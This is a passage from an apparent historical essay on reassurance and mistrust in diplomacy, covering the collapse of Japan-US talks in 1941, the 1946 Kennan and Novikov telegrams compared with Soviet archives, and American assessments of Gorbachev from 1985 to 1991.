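Barnhart and Copeland explain why Japan was expanding southward, and Utley and Sagan explain why it went to war in December. The July conference had accepted the risk of war before the freeze, so the embargo cannot have created Japan's aims. But several naval leaders had been reluctant to fight the United States, and the loss of oil made their caution much harder to defend. The embargo failed to deter Japan from attacking southward and very probably made the attack come sooner.

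The Americans considered a three-month truce with Japan, which Hull drafted in November 1941 and described in a document reposted in *Japanese-American relations*. Japan would leave southern Indochina and limit its troops in the north. In return it could buy food, some cotton, and a small monthly amount of oil for civilians. The Chinese foreign minister feared that the news would break his country's will to resist. In a message reposted in the same collection, Churchill asked Roosevelt whether the Chinese leader Chiang Kai-shek was not getting "a very thin diet", and added that the Japanese seemed very unsure of themselves. Hull dropped the truce and never showed it to Japan.

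Tokyo might well have refused it, since Japan's own terms included enough oil for all its needs and an end to American interference in its war in China. Roosevelt also had reason to be suspicious, because Japan had moved into southern Indochina during earlier talks. On 27 November he told the Japanese envoys that the move had been like a dousing of cold water.

Craigie thought that Britain and the United States had missed a real chance. In September he complained to London that the Americans were quibbling over words while the best opportunity since his arrival slipped away. In a report after he came home, he argued that a compromise in late November could have postponed the war, perhaps for good. Churchill was furious and replied that Japan's attack on the United States had been a blessing. Craigie probably overrated the chance of a lasting settlement, because the Japanese army would not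 leave China. His case for a delay is stronger, because Japan's hopes of ending the war on good terms depended heavily on Germany, and on 5 December Soviet forces began to drive the Germans back from Moscow.

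## The Kennan and Novikov telegrams of 1946

The wartime alliance between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union broke down soon after Germany and Japan were defeated. In February 1946 George Kennan, an American diplomat in Moscow, sent Washington a long telegram about Soviet aims. In September Nikolai Novikov, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, sent Moscow one about American aims. Each man argued that the other country was hostile for reasons of its own, and that his own side had done little to cause it. Both telegrams are now public, as are enough Soviet records from those months to test their claims.

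### Kennan's telegram

Kennan was running the embassy while the ambassador was away. According to American Heritage's *From World War to Cold War*, he had been trying for some time to make Washington understand Soviet intentions when the Treasury sent him a routine query about why the Russians were being difficult about the World Bank. In *George Kennan's 'Long Telegram'*, Kennan (1946) apologised for burdening the telegraph line and answered in five parts.

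Kennan began by describing the world as Soviet propaganda presented it. In this view, capitalist countries surrounded the Soviet Union and could not live in permanent peace with it. They were bound to quarrel among themselves, especially Britain and the United States, and some might attack the Soviet Union to escape their own troubles. Soviet policy therefore had to strengthen the country, weaken the capitalist powers and deepen the divisions between them.

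Kennan thought Soviet doctrine about the capitalist world was mostly false, and that the war had just disproved it, since capitalist countries had fought on the Soviet side. Because the doctrine survived anyway, he inferred that it met some need inside Russia. In his account, Russians first felt insecure as farmers on an open plain beside fierce nomads. Their rulers later feared that their archaic form of government could not stand comparison with the West. They dreaded what would happen if Russians learned the truth about the outside world, or foreigners learned the truth about Russia. They had come to seek security "only in patient but deadly struggle for total destruction of rival power". They could not give up Marxism, because it justified dictatorship, and they did not know how to rule any other way.

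The Soviet Union Kennan described fits neither type in reassurance theory. Its rulers are insecure, which would normally be a reason to reassure them, but they fear the mere existence of richer and freer societies, which the United States could do little about. Jervis observes that even when a state's motives are defensive, conciliating it is as fruitless as appeasing an aggressor if nobody can reassure it. Kennan made a similar point when he wrote that offence and defence were "inextricably confused" in Russia's long expansion.

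Kennan expected the Soviet government to arm, hide its weaknesses, and push its frontiers outward wherever the time seemed right. For the moment that meant northern Iran, Turkey and possibly the Danish island of Bornholm. Later it might mean a port on the Persian Gulf, or a base near Gibraltar if communists took over Spain. He expected Moscow to stay in the United Nations as long as this was useful. Less openly, it would work through communist parties, trade unions, youth leagues and churches to stir up unrest in the West, undermine colonial rule and turn Britain and the United States against each other.

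Hardly any cooperative act by Moscow could have changed Kennan's mind. If it offered trade or cultural exchange, he expected lip service and visits with a "superabundance of vodka and speeches". But he also made a prediction that events could contradict. He wrote that Soviet power, unlike Hitler's, did not work to fixed plans or take unnecessary risks. In his view, it did not respond to reason but was "highly sensitive to logic of force", and it usually withdrew when it met strong resistance.

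Kennan thought the problem could be solved without a general war. He wrote that the Soviet Union was weaker than the West and had yet to show that it could survive another change of leader, since Lenin's death had shaken it for fifteen years. He advised Americans to study the Soviet movement as calmly as a doctor studies an unruly patient, tell the public the facts, put their own society in order, and offer exhausted Europeans some guidance. Finally, he advised them not to become like the people they were dealing with. He did not recommend an alliance or a particular level of military forces, and he did not mention the atomic bomb.

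### Novikov's telegram

Novikov (1946) opened *Telegram from Nikolai Novikov, Soviet Ambassador to the US* with his conclusion that American policy reflected the imperialism of monopoly capital (the Soviet term for big business) and a desire for world domination. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, underlined those last words in his copy. Another English translation, *The Novikov Telegram*, has the slightly milder "world supremacy".

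Novikov wrote that American reactionaries had hoped to enter the war late, after their rivals had exhausted one another. They had expected Germany to destroy the Soviet Union or weaken it so much that it would have to beg for American help. Instead, Soviet troops were in Germany and governments friendly to Moscow ruled the countries in between, which he thought made the Soviet Union the chief obstacle to American expansion. He said American policy had changed since the wartime alliance because Roosevelt, who had wanted to cooperate, was dead, and Harry Truman and his secretary of state, James Byrnes, had let the most conservative Democrats join forces with the Republicans. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary and the best-known defender of Roosevelt's approach, had resigned a week before the telegram.

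Kennan had argued from Russian history and gave almost no figures, but Novikov gave many. He reported that the Americans planned 228 bases, supporting bases and radio stations in the Atlantic and 258 in the Pacific, some of them more than 10,000 kilometres from home. They would spend $13 billion on the army and navy in 1946–47, over ten times as much as in 1938. He also reported that the army was growing. It was much larger than before the war, but it had shrunk from about eight million soldiers in the spring of 1945 to fewer than two million by the summer of 1946. Novikov used 1938 as his baseline, although signs of demobilisation would have been easy to find.

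Novikov expected Washington to push Soviet influence out of neighbouring countries by supporting reactionaries there. He thought the Americans were preparing to end the occupation of Germany before disarming it, because they counted on having it on their side in a future war. He believed the most warlike American circles were planning that war against the Soviet Union, although nobody could yet tell when it would come. He included the columnist Walter Lippmann among those calling for an attack. This was a poor example, because Lippmann wrote the best-known criticism of American containment policy the following year.

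Novikov stopped there, without recommending anything.

### Molotov's part in it

It is uncertain how much of the telegram was Novikov's own. Not Even Past's *After WWII a Soviet View of U.S. Intentions* leaves open whether he was reporting what he believed about American policy or what he thought his superiors wanted to read. *Reluctant Diplomat* (Kubyshkin and Kurilla, 2024) reviews the dispute about who shaped the telegram. The Russian historian Vladimir Pechatnov believes that Novikov wrote it on Molotov's direct order and under his control, while John Lewis Gaddis believes that Molotov all but dictated it. Novikov mentioned it only briefly in his memoirs.

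Novikov's later actions suggest that he was less alarmed than he had sounded. In 1947 he told audiences in Miami and Chicago that the two countries could cooperate in peace as they had in war. Ambassadors often make such speeches, so the speeches are weak evidence of his views. He showed more courage at a meeting in Moscow, where he complained that red tape over cultural visits was creating the impression of an iron curtain. In late summer he sent Molotov another paper, half of which described the serious obstacles to American expansion. The embassy's counsellor, Tarasenko, then wrote to Molotov that the Americans were directly preparing for war, and that the ambassador was mistaken to think they were only blackmailing the Soviet Union. Within three weeks Novikov had lost his post for failing to justify the Central Committee's trust. Kubyshkin and Kurilla add that by then even his 1946 telegram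 seemed too mild in Moscow.

Novikov would probably have written much the same telegram whether he believed all of it or half of it, so it is better evidence of what Molotov wanted to read than of what Novikov thought. Kennan had a reason to exaggerate, because he was trying to shake a government that he thought had ignored him. But nobody in Washington had told him what to conclude, and his telegram made his career.

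Historians knew nothing of Novikov's telegram until the Moscow journal *Mezhdunarodnaya Zhizn* printed it in 1990, a year after his death. The United States Institute of Peace published it in English in 1991, in a collection that also included Kennan's telegram and a similar one by the British diplomat Frank Roberts. *Origins of the Cold War* (Jensen, 1993) is a reissue of that collection.

### How far they mirror each other

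Two judgements are mirror images if each side describes the other as the aggressor and itself as acting in defence.

| Subject | Kennan on the Soviet Union | Novikov on the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The other side's aim | To weaken and divide the capitalist powers and extend Soviet rule where it can | World domination |
| Where the aim comes from | Insecure rulers who need a hostile outside world to justify dictatorship | Business in search of markets, and the reactionaries who displaced Roosevelt's supporters |
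| His own side's motives | Friendly. The idea of an attack on the Soviet Union is "sheerest nonsense". | Protective. Soviet troops abroad ensure that nobody attacks through Germany again. |
| Risk of war | Low, if the West is strong and united | Serious. The Americans are preparing for one, at an unknown date. |
| Bases | Moscow may ask for them on the Persian Gulf or near Gibraltar. | Washington plans hundreds, some within reach of Soviet territory. |
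| Loans | Credits might buy some polite words about trade. | Credits open countries to American business and make Britain dependent. |
| Allies | Moscow will try to divide Britain from America. | Britain and America work together against Moscow but will fall out. |

The two telegrams explain the other side's motives in very similar ways. Each man traced the other side's hostility to its domestic system, and neither asked whether his own government had given the other a reason to be afraid. Kennan did not mention the atomic bomb. Novikov described the visits of American warships to the eastern Mediterranean as a threat to southern Russia, but left out the Soviet demands on Turkey that had helped prompt those visits.

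Kennan and Novikov differed more over whether the other side was afraid. Kennan explained Soviet behaviour mainly by fear, though he thought the fear irrational. Novikov never suggested that American leaders might be afraid of the Soviet Union. He said they stirred up a fear of war among ordinary people to get their military budgets approved. Kennan also described a cautious opponent that would back away from a fight, while Novikov described one that was planning to start a war.

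The closest American counterpart to Novikov's telegram is a report that Truman's aides Clark Clifford and George Elsey gave the president on 24 September 1946. Novikov's telegram is dated three days later. Clifford and Elsey drew on Kennan, but they wrote far more about military power and advised the United States to be ready to wage atomic and biological war if necessary. Truman thought the report so explosive that he had every copy locked away.

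Novikov's telegram supports Kennan on one point. Kennan had reported that Soviet doctrine treated rivalry between Britain and America as the greatest conflict in the capitalist world. Seven months later Novikov wrote at length about that rivalry and assured Moscow that cooperation between the two countries could not last. The cooperation did last, and in 1949 Britain and America founded NATO with ten other countries. Treating the telegrams as mirror images can hide this difference, because two assessments can have the same structure without being equally accurate.

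### Iran and Turkey in the archives

Soviet and British troops had occupied Iran during the war and were due to leave by 2 March 1946. In July 1945 the Soviet Politburo had secretly ordered officials to organise a separatist movement in northern Iran. Kennan did not know about the order, but it supports his suspicion. The Soviet troops stayed past the deadline, and the United States backed Iran's complaint at the United Nations. By May Stalin had withdrawn the troops in return for the promise of an oil concession, which the Iranian parliament later refused to ratify.

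Kennan had predicted this, but Western resistance was only one of Stalin's reasons. Natalia Yegorova's *The "Iran Crisis" of 1945–46* (1996) discusses a letter of May 1946 in which Stalin explained the withdrawal to the disappointed separatist leader. If Soviet troops could stay in Iran, he wrote, then the British could stay in Egypt and Greece and the Americans in China and Iceland. He said he had withdrawn them to take that argument away from the British and Americans.

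In 1945 the Soviet government had also demanded land in eastern Turkey and bases on the straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean. It pressed for the bases again in August 1946. Truman decided to resist, even if it meant war, and Moscow let the matter drop that autumn. Molotov said in old age that it was a good thing the Soviets had retreated in time. Khrushchev told his colleagues much the same in 1957.

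Jervis considers the more innocent explanations, that Stalin wanted only oil from Iran and the old tsarist border with Turkey. But he argues that success in either place would probably have led to further gains, and that Stalin almost certainly saw this. Stalin showed restraint elsewhere, especially in Greece, but mostly where he expected the West to react strongly. Jervis also notes that Maxim Litvinov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, privately told an American correspondent in 1946 that Moscow would answer Western concessions with more demands.

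### Stalin's cables about Germany and Eastern Europe

Stalin seldom put his reasons on paper, but in September 1945 Molotov was in London negotiating with the British and Americans, so Stalin had to send him instructions by cable. *The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will…* (Pechatnov, 1999) contains long extracts from their cables.

In London, Byrnes proposed a treaty to keep Germany disarmed for 20 to 25 years. Soviet leaders feared a German revival more than almost anything, and Molotov recommended supporting the idea if the Americans made some concessions in the Balkans. Stalin overruled him, believing that Byrnes wanted to distract Moscow from Japan, get Soviet consent to an equal American role in Europe, devalue Moscow's existing alliances, and undercut future ones with countries such as Romania and Finland. He told Molotov to insist on a similar pact against Japan first, which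 Pechatnov reads as a way to kill the proposal.

The treaty Byrnes offered would have been a fairly large commitment, tying the United States to Europe for a generation. A government that planned to use Germany against the Soviet Union would have been less likely to offer it. But Byrnes's plan also involved gradually ending the occupation, so a government that mainly wanted Soviet troops out of Germany might have offered it too, and Stalin had some reason to be suspicious. Stalin's own list is more revealing, because he objected to American influence in Europe whatever happened to Germany. A year later, Novikov accused the Americans of wanting to revive German power and did not mention that they had offered a treaty against it.

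Stalin told Molotov to make no concessions on Romania, where Washington and London refused to recognise a government that Moscow controlled. He was willing for the conference to fail, and it did. He also wanted the Soviet Union to administer Tripolitania, in what is now Libya, and to keep a few warships in its ports. That request is hard to explain as defence of the Soviet frontier, though it was not outrageous, since the Americans had agreed in principle that Moscow could have some such territory and Britain had plenty of its own.

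The cables also contain some support for the security dilemma. Pechatnov thinks the American atomic bomb made Stalin more aggressive in these talks, because he saw toughness as the best way to make the bomb look useless. Byrnes saw the toughness but not the reason for it, and remembered the conference as a test of strength. Stalin resented the Americans' refusal even to discuss giving him a share in running occupied Japan, where they behaved much as he did in Romania.

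Stalin also misread his allies. He rebuked Molotov for letting France and China join the discussions, partly because he found it easier to play Britain and America off against each other when only three powers took part. Pechatnov describes British and American unity as an unpleasant surprise for Stalin. Jervis doubts that the capitalist countries would have united if Stalin had not assumed that they were bound to quarrel.

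### What American records show

Novikov was right about the bases. Melvyn Leffler's *A Preponderance of Power* (1992) shows that American officers began planning a worldwide network during the war, before they had settled on the Soviet Union as the likely enemy. They wanted to be able to meet another attack like Pearl Harbor far from the United States. A Soviet officer looking at a map of the planned bases would have seen airfields within range of Soviet cities. By the summer of 1946 American planners were also studying a possible war with the Soviet Union. Military staffs routinely make such studies, and no American record shows that Truman's government intended to start a war.

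Novikov's claim that Washington wanted to reduce Soviet influence in neighbouring countries holds up better. NSC 20/4, an American policy paper that Jervis quotes, set the objectives of reducing Soviet power until it no longer threatened other nations' independence and changing how Russia's government dealt with the world. NSC 20/4 described American motives as defensive, but Jervis concedes that in practice such efforts looked just like expansion. But the paper dates from November 1948, after the communist coup in Czechoslovakia and the start of the Berlin blockade, so it is only weak evidence of what Truman wanted in 1946.

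### Security dilemma or clash of aims

If the Cold War had been a pure security dilemma, both sides would have accepted the world as it was in 1945, and only the fear of being cheated would have prevented a settlement. Jervis finds that the United States comes fairly close to fitting this description. It had most of what it wanted and would gladly have kept things as they were. Soviet leaders expected history to lead other countries to communism and thought it their duty to help. Researchers have found no serious plan in the Soviet archives for an unprovoked attack on Western Europe, but they have also found little sign that Stalin would have answered American restraint with his own. He needed foreign enemies to justify his rule at home, as Kennan had argued. Jervis thinks Stalin's outlook and conduct were enough to cause the Cold War, though it might have happened without him.

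Leffler puts more weight on fear. He argues that American officials worried less about a Soviet invasion than about hungry and demoralised Europeans turning to their own communist parties. In *Inside Enemy Archives* (first published in 1996), he accepts that the new documents show that the Soviet system was as revolting as its harshest critics had charged, but denies that they show a plan for world revolution. He thinks Soviet leaders were concerned mainly about their borders and a revival of Germany and Japan. Marc Trachtenberg objected that Leffler made too little of the Soviet threat. Gaddis, in *We Now Know* (1997), argued that some kind of cold war was unavoidable as long as Stalin ran the Soviet Union.

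Other historians see both fear and ambition behind Soviet policy. *The Cold War and Soviet Insecurity* (Mastny, 1996) attributes the conflict to a Soviet craving for security that nothing could satisfy. *Inside the Kremlin's Cold War* (Zubok and Pleshakov, 1997) describes a Stalin who dreamed of both communist revolution and a global empire. It also finds that Kremlin leaders were cautious but still set off the gravest crises of the Cold War, in Korea, Berlin and Cuba. These crises count against Kennan's claim that Soviet leaders took no unnecessary risks. The leaders avoided the risks they recognised, but they sometimes failed to see that an action was risky.

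A ruler who feels safe only when his neighbours obey him is both insecure and expansionist. Stalin could get what he wanted in Poland and Romania only by taking away their independence, so his aims there were expansionist even if he acted out of fear. Roosevelt and Churchill had hoped that Eastern European countries would run their own affairs without threatening Moscow, roughly as Finland later did. Jervis doubts that this could have lasted. Stalin tolerated no dissent, and most people in these countries were so hostile to the Soviet Union that any government they chose freely would have alarmed him. Better understanding between Washington and Moscow would not have removed that problem.

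Deborah Larson's *Anatomy of Mistrust* (1997) argues that the superpowers missed agreements both would have preferred because neither trusted the other to keep them. Her strongest cases come after Stalin's death. Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the early Cold War. Kydd reasons that trustworthy states can usually find some way to reassure each other, so a long conflict is evidence that at least one side was not trustworthy. He thinks American mistrust of Stalin was probably justified.

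For 1945 and 1946, the London cables support Kydd's view. Byrnes made an offer that addressed Stalin's greatest declared fear, and Stalin suspected a trick. One offer is limited evidence, and the United States could have done more to ease Soviet fears about the atomic bomb. But it is hard to think of an American promise that would have persuaded Stalin to forgo his own.

The security dilemma explains more about the later arms race. After the mid-1960s, when each side could survive a nuclear attack and strike back, Jervis finds that leaders in both capitals feared falling behind more than they hoped to get ahead. The Soviet army in Europe was larger than it needed to be and organised for attack, so Western governments had to assume the worst. The nuclear options the Americans developed in response threatened the Soviet Union. A more defensive posture would have served Soviet interests, as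 Mikhail Gorbachev eventually recognised.

### Kennan's complaint

Kennan introduced the word "containment" in a 1947 *Foreign Affairs* article signed "X", not in his telegram, and spent much of his life objecting to how the idea was applied. In his 1967 memoirs, he wrote that he had meant the political containment of a political threat, and blamed himself for not making this clear. He wanted to restore the confidence and economies of countries where communists might take power from within. According to Milestone Documents' *George Kennan*, Washington did carry out the idea almost entirely as a military policy. In a 1996 interview for CNN's series on the Cold War, excerpted by the National Security Archive, Kennan blamed that military interpretation for much of the length and expense of the conflict.

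When Kennan reread his telegram in the 1960s, he felt "horrified amusement", because much of it sounded to him like a pamphlet written to frighten the public about communism.

Kennan's complaint is fair with regard to his advice, which was nearly all about education, economic health and self-confidence. But he had not told his readers in Washington that he did not expect a Soviet attack. He had also written that an opponent of the Soviet Union with enough force, and a clear readiness to use it, would rarely have to use it, and he had compared the task of dealing with the Soviets to solving a major strategic problem in war. Officials who wanted a bigger military budget could quote both passages without distorting them.

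## American readings of Gorbachev, 1985 to 1991

After Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985, he offered to scrap missiles and disband tank divisions, and American officials had to judge what he intended. By the end of 1991 he had given up control of Eastern Europe, and the Soviet Union had broken up. Reassurance theory relies on this case more than on any other, because Gorbachev made large concessions and many Americans did come to see his country differently. It is harder to establish whether they changed their minds because of the concessions or because of Soviet weakness.

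### What Gorbachev gave up

Gorbachev's first gestures required relatively little sacrifice. In August 1985, for example, he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Americans kept testing and mostly treated the offer as propaganda.

Gorbachev gave up more in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987. It abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, so the Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Blanton writes in *U.S. Policy and the Revolutions of 1989* that American hardliners had proposed abolishing intermediate-range missiles mainly because they were sure Moscow would refuse. Gorbachev also accepted inspections on Soviet soil, including a permanent American post outside a missile factory. Soviet negotiators soon offered more openness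 than Washington wanted. When Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet general staff, proposed letting inspectors count the bombs on each bomber, the American negotiator objected.

Soviet troops had been fighting in Afghanistan since 1979. In September 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, privately told the Americans that the troops would leave, and Gorbachev announced the withdrawal in February 1988. The last of roughly 100,000 soldiers left a year later, although the Soviet Union kept arming the Afghan government.

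On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 people, about a tenth of the total, within two years and ask for nothing in return. He would also remove 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery systems and 800 combat aircraft from Eastern Europe and the western Soviet Union. Half of the tanks would come from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with 50,000 troops and six tank divisions. The Los Angeles Times' *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts* calculated that these withdrawals would remove only 10% of the Soviet soldiers in those countries but more than 40% of the tank divisions, which any invasion of Western Europe would have needed most.

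In the same speech Gorbachev said that every country had the right to choose its own system, without exception. Events in Eastern Europe tested whether he meant it in 1989. Poland elected a parliament that chose a non-communist prime minister, Hungary let East Germans leave for the West, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November. More than 300,000 Soviet troops in East Germany stayed in their barracks. Gorbachev probably had not expected to lose so much, since he was surprised when the allies rejected communism altogether, according to the preface of the CIA's *At Cold War's End*. He still did not use force when he saw what he would lose, and that restraint is better evidence of his aims than the speech.

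### Reagan and Shultz

Ronald Reagan took about three years to change his mind about Gorbachev's intentions. In December 1985 he believed that Gorbachev was still dedicated to traditional Soviet goals, and in 1986 he said he had no illusions about Soviet intentions. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* describes how Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, began to reconsider in 1987, when Gorbachev accepted the American terms on missiles, and were convinced by two events in the spring of 1988.

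In 1988, two developments suggested to American officials that Soviet aims were changing. The first was the start of the withdrawal from Afghanistan, which Secretary of State George Shultz thought would break the principle that Moscow never let go of a country it held. The second was Gorbachev's programme for a Communist Party conference that summer, which proposed contested elections, secret ballots, term limits and independent courts. Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow, read a draft on the way to a summit there and told Reagan that they were in a new ball game. In Moscow a few days later, Reagan said that his description of the Soviet Union as an evil empire had referred to "another time, another era".

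Reagan also relied on much weaker evidence. He liked Gorbachev, whom he had met at four summits, and thought him sincere. He had given Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to emigrate, and when some received exit permits, he counted this among the "real deeds" from Moscow. Gorbachev gave up almost nothing by granting a few permits. Chamberlain had trusted his impression of Hitler in much the same way and been wrong, so Reagan's success is weak evidence that meeting a rival is a good way to judge his intentions.

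Reagan more usefully named in advance the changes he wanted to see, including a withdrawal from Afghanistan, freer emigration and more religious freedom. Chamberlain had no such list when he flew to Berchtesgaden. An observer who names the changes in advance cannot decide afterwards which actions count as evidence.

### Weinberger, Gates and the intelligence estimates

Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary until November 1987, never changed his mind about Soviet intentions. In 1990 he wrote that Gorbachev had given the Americans exactly the missile treaty they wanted, but that neither this nor the retreat from Afghanistan meant Moscow had abandoned its aggressive designs. In 2002 he was still pointing out that Gorbachev was a committed communist. Weinberger had less contact with Soviet leaders than Reagan and Shultz did, which may partly explain his view. But if he judged Soviet intentions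 by Gorbachev's belief in communism, no withdrawal could have changed his mind.

Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director, argued in a November 1987 memorandum that Gorbachev wanted a breathing space to rebuild the economy before increasing Soviet power again. He expected Gorbachev to protect existing Soviet military advantages and remain committed to adventures in the Third World. Within weeks, Gorbachev signed a treaty giving up a large advantage in missiles, and within three months he announced the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan. In October 1988 Gates was still telling audiences that Gorbachev wanted Western technology for the Soviet military.

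The formal intelligence estimates also changed slowly. Yarhi-Milo finds that analysts inferred Soviet aims mainly from Soviet forces, which they believed were still modernising. Through 1987 and 1988 they described Gorbachev's initiatives as tactical, and they did not revise this view until mid-1989. Inferring aims from forces meant they would detect a change late, because a government can change its aims years before it changes its arsenal.

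The estimate issued shortly before Gorbachev's UN speech predicted that Moscow would rather trade cuts with NATO than make them alone. It allowed for small unilateral withdrawals, but said that Moscow might pass off a reorganisation as a reduction. Douglas MacEachin, the CIA's senior Soviet analyst, was testifying to a Senate committee while Gorbachev spoke. In the testimony, which the National Security Archive has published, he said that if his office had predicted a cut of 500,000 troops a week earlier, "we would have been told we were crazy". He also said that the government had never really studied whether the Soviet political system might be heading for transformation, and that he would not have published such a study if it had existed. An analyst who read Gorbachev correctly would therefore have had trouble getting that judgement to the president.

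Gates had a better argument in 1989, when he was deputy national security adviser. According to *Time*, he wrote that American policy had to rest on the nature of the Soviet system, not on the personalities of its leaders. In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB joined a coup against Gorbachev. It collapsed after three days, but Gates had been right to worry about who might replace Gorbachev.

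### Bush's pause

George H. W. Bush was more doubtful than Reagan, whom he served as vice-president. Asked about the friendly scenes in Moscow in June 1988, he said the Cold War was not over. As president-elect, he met Gorbachev in New York just after the UN speech and said he would need a little time to review the issues.

Bush ordered the review in February 1989. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, thought Gorbachev might be more dangerous than earlier Soviet leaders, because their aggression had always ended Western wishful thinking. Matlock sent three cables from Moscow arguing that the Soviet Union had in effect declared its system bankrupt and could not go back. In April the intelligence agencies reported in writing that their analysts disagreed. Some thought the new policies were largely tactical, while others saw a lasting change in how Moscow defined its interests.

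The review produced little. According to World History Commons' *National Security Directive 23*, Scowcroft had his staff write a new directive that set out a policy of testing whether Soviet reform was real. Bush used its phrase "beyond containment" in speeches from May but did not sign the directive until September. It called for a smaller and less threatening Soviet force, more democracy at home, and self-determination in Eastern Europe. Blanton objects that Gorbachev had met every major condition while the Americans were still drafting them.

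This is somewhat unfair to Bush. In the spring of 1989 it made sense to wait and verify the troop cuts, because Gorbachev had announced them but had hardly begun them. Even when complete, they would leave Soviet conventional forces in Europe larger than NATO's. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* asked, reasonably, whether Moscow would disband combat units or construction brigades.

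But Bush and his advisers also delayed because they worried about Gorbachev's popularity in Western Europe. In May 1989 Gorbachev told James Baker, the new secretary of state, that he would withdraw 500 short-range nuclear weapons from Eastern Europe, and offered to remove all such missiles by 1991. Baker called this "patently one-sided", because the Soviet Union had far more of them, and thought it was meant to split NATO. Bush's staff suggested cutting American troops in NATO by 25% if Moscow came down to the same number, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff got the cut reduced to about 10%.

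Gorbachev mistook this caution for an attempt to replace him. In June he told the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, that the White House had a special group for discrediting him and his reforms. The group existed, under Condoleezza Rice, but its task was to prepare for the possibility that he would lose power.

Bush began to change course in July, when reform communists in Poland and Hungary urged him to meet Gorbachev. He avoided gloating as communist governments fell that autumn. The U.S. State Department's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union* describes him as careful not to worsen Gorbachev's position, which suggests that he now thought Gorbachev worth keeping in power. They met at Malta in December. In American Diplomacy's *The Christmas Gift That Keeps Giving* (2024), a diplomat who was there recalls that Moscow promised not to intervene in Eastern Europe and Washington promised not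 to take advantage of that restraint.

### Whether costly signals changed American minds

Kydd applied his theory of costly signals to Gorbachev and argued that only actions that involved a large sacrifice, such as the withdrawals from Afghanistan and Eastern Europe, reassured the Americans. Glaser argues that the kind of forces involved also mattered. Pulling tank divisions out of East Germany made an invasion harder, so NATO could learn more about Soviet aims from that withdrawal than from an equal saving elsewhere in the budget.

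To establish this, Kydd and Glaser have to show that American opinion moved because of the Soviet actions that required real sacrifice, and that an expansionist Soviet leader would have been much less likely to take them. Reagan and Shultz changed their minds at about the time the theory predicts. But officials can interpret the same action very differently. Weinberger dismissed the signals that required sacrifice, and Reagan was impressed by ones that required little, so Yarhi-Milo finds only moderate support for the theory.

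Haas (2007), in *The United States and the End of the Cold War*, compared when American leaders changed their assessments with when Soviet power, foreign policy and domestic politics changed. He found the closest match with domestic reform, which fits Matlock's excitement about the party conference. But Gorbachev began withdrawing troops from Afghanistan and proposed contested elections within a few months of each other, so timing alone cannot separate their effects well.

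*Getting Your Message Across*, a dissertation on nine Soviet attempts at reassurance, argues that American officials believed a signal when the leader sending it took a political risk at home. Gorbachev took one with the UN speech. His adviser Anatoly Chernyaev noted how nervous Gorbachev was when he told the Politburo in November 1988 that the cuts would be unilateral. Gorbachev never gave the full Politburo the numbers, and he refused to publish the defence budget because he feared that the true figure, by his account more than twice the American level, would discredit his new foreign policy. The Americans could not see most of this. Contested elections, however, put him at risk in public, which may be why the elections were so persuasive.

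### The argument from decline

Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, argue that the Soviet Union retreated largely because it could no longer afford to compete with the United States. In the decade before Gorbachev took power, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one. Defence took a rising share of Soviet output, 15–20%, and subsidies to Eastern Europe were becoming harder to bear. Soviet officers expected microelectronics to transform warfare, but in 1987 the Soviet Union made only 51,000 personal computers, while the United States made more than 8.6 million. Gorbachev told the Politburo in October 1986 that the Soviet Union would lose another round of the arms race because it was already at the limit of its capabilities.

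The best evidence for this argument comes from men who disliked Gorbachev's ideas. Marshal Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister who joined the 1991 coup, later said that the Soviet Union absolutely had to get out of the Cold War and lacked the power to oppose NATO. Akhromeyev told Shultz in 1987 that his country had accepted such a lopsided missile treaty because it was in trouble. Oleg Baklanov, who oversaw the defence industry, did resist the argument. He estimated the defence burden at less than 12% of output, but later conceded that it might have been 15%.

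Gorbachev's concessions reveal little about his aims if economic need would have driven almost any Soviet leader to make them. Suppose economic decline makes 95% of states with limited aims retreat, and 80% of expansionist states. An observer who initially thinks a state is equally likely to be either kind should, after seeing it retreat, be only 54% confident that its aims are limited. American intelligence analysts reasoned roughly this way at the time. They attributed Gorbachev's cooperation to Soviet economic trouble and concluded that his goals had not changed.

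Brooks and Wohlforth do not claim that economics determined each decision. To support that claim, they would have to show that a hardline government would have made much the same concessions, and their evidence is better for some concessions than for others.

| Concession | What economic need explains | What it explains less well |
|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | Hope of better relations and Western technology | Giving up more than twice as many missiles, and letting inspectors in |
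| Afghanistan | The cost of a war that was going badly | Very little |
| UN speech | The defence burden and a shortage of recruits | Removing front-line tank divisions without asking NATO for anything |
| Eastern Europe | The burden of subsidies, and the trade that a crackdown would have cost | Accepting the loss of the whole bloc |
| Contested elections | A need to shake up the economy | Weakening the party's own hold on power |

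The withdrawal from Afghanistan, which so impressed Reagan and Shultz, is therefore weak evidence of limited aims, because an expansionist government may also abandon a war it cannot win. Restraint in Eastern Europe is stronger evidence, even though Leonid Brezhnev's Politburo had privately ruled out invading Poland in 1980–81. Brezhnev could count on Polish communists to impose martial law for him, whereas Gorbachev encouraged their successors to share power in 1989. China's leaders sent troops against demonstrators in Beijing that June, which showed that a communist government under pressure could still use violence.

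Akhromeyev and Yazov agreed that the Soviet Union had to cut its forces, but neither seems to have wanted to give up Eastern Europe. Brooks and Wohlforth also doubt that Gorbachev meant to rebuild Soviet strength and then challenge the United States again, though they suspect he may have let some hardliners think so. If he did, those hardliners believed roughly what Gates believed about him. On balance, decline forced Moscow to change course in the 1980s, and Gorbachev's aims explain a good part of how far and how peacefully it did so.

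### Trust and the loss of Soviet power

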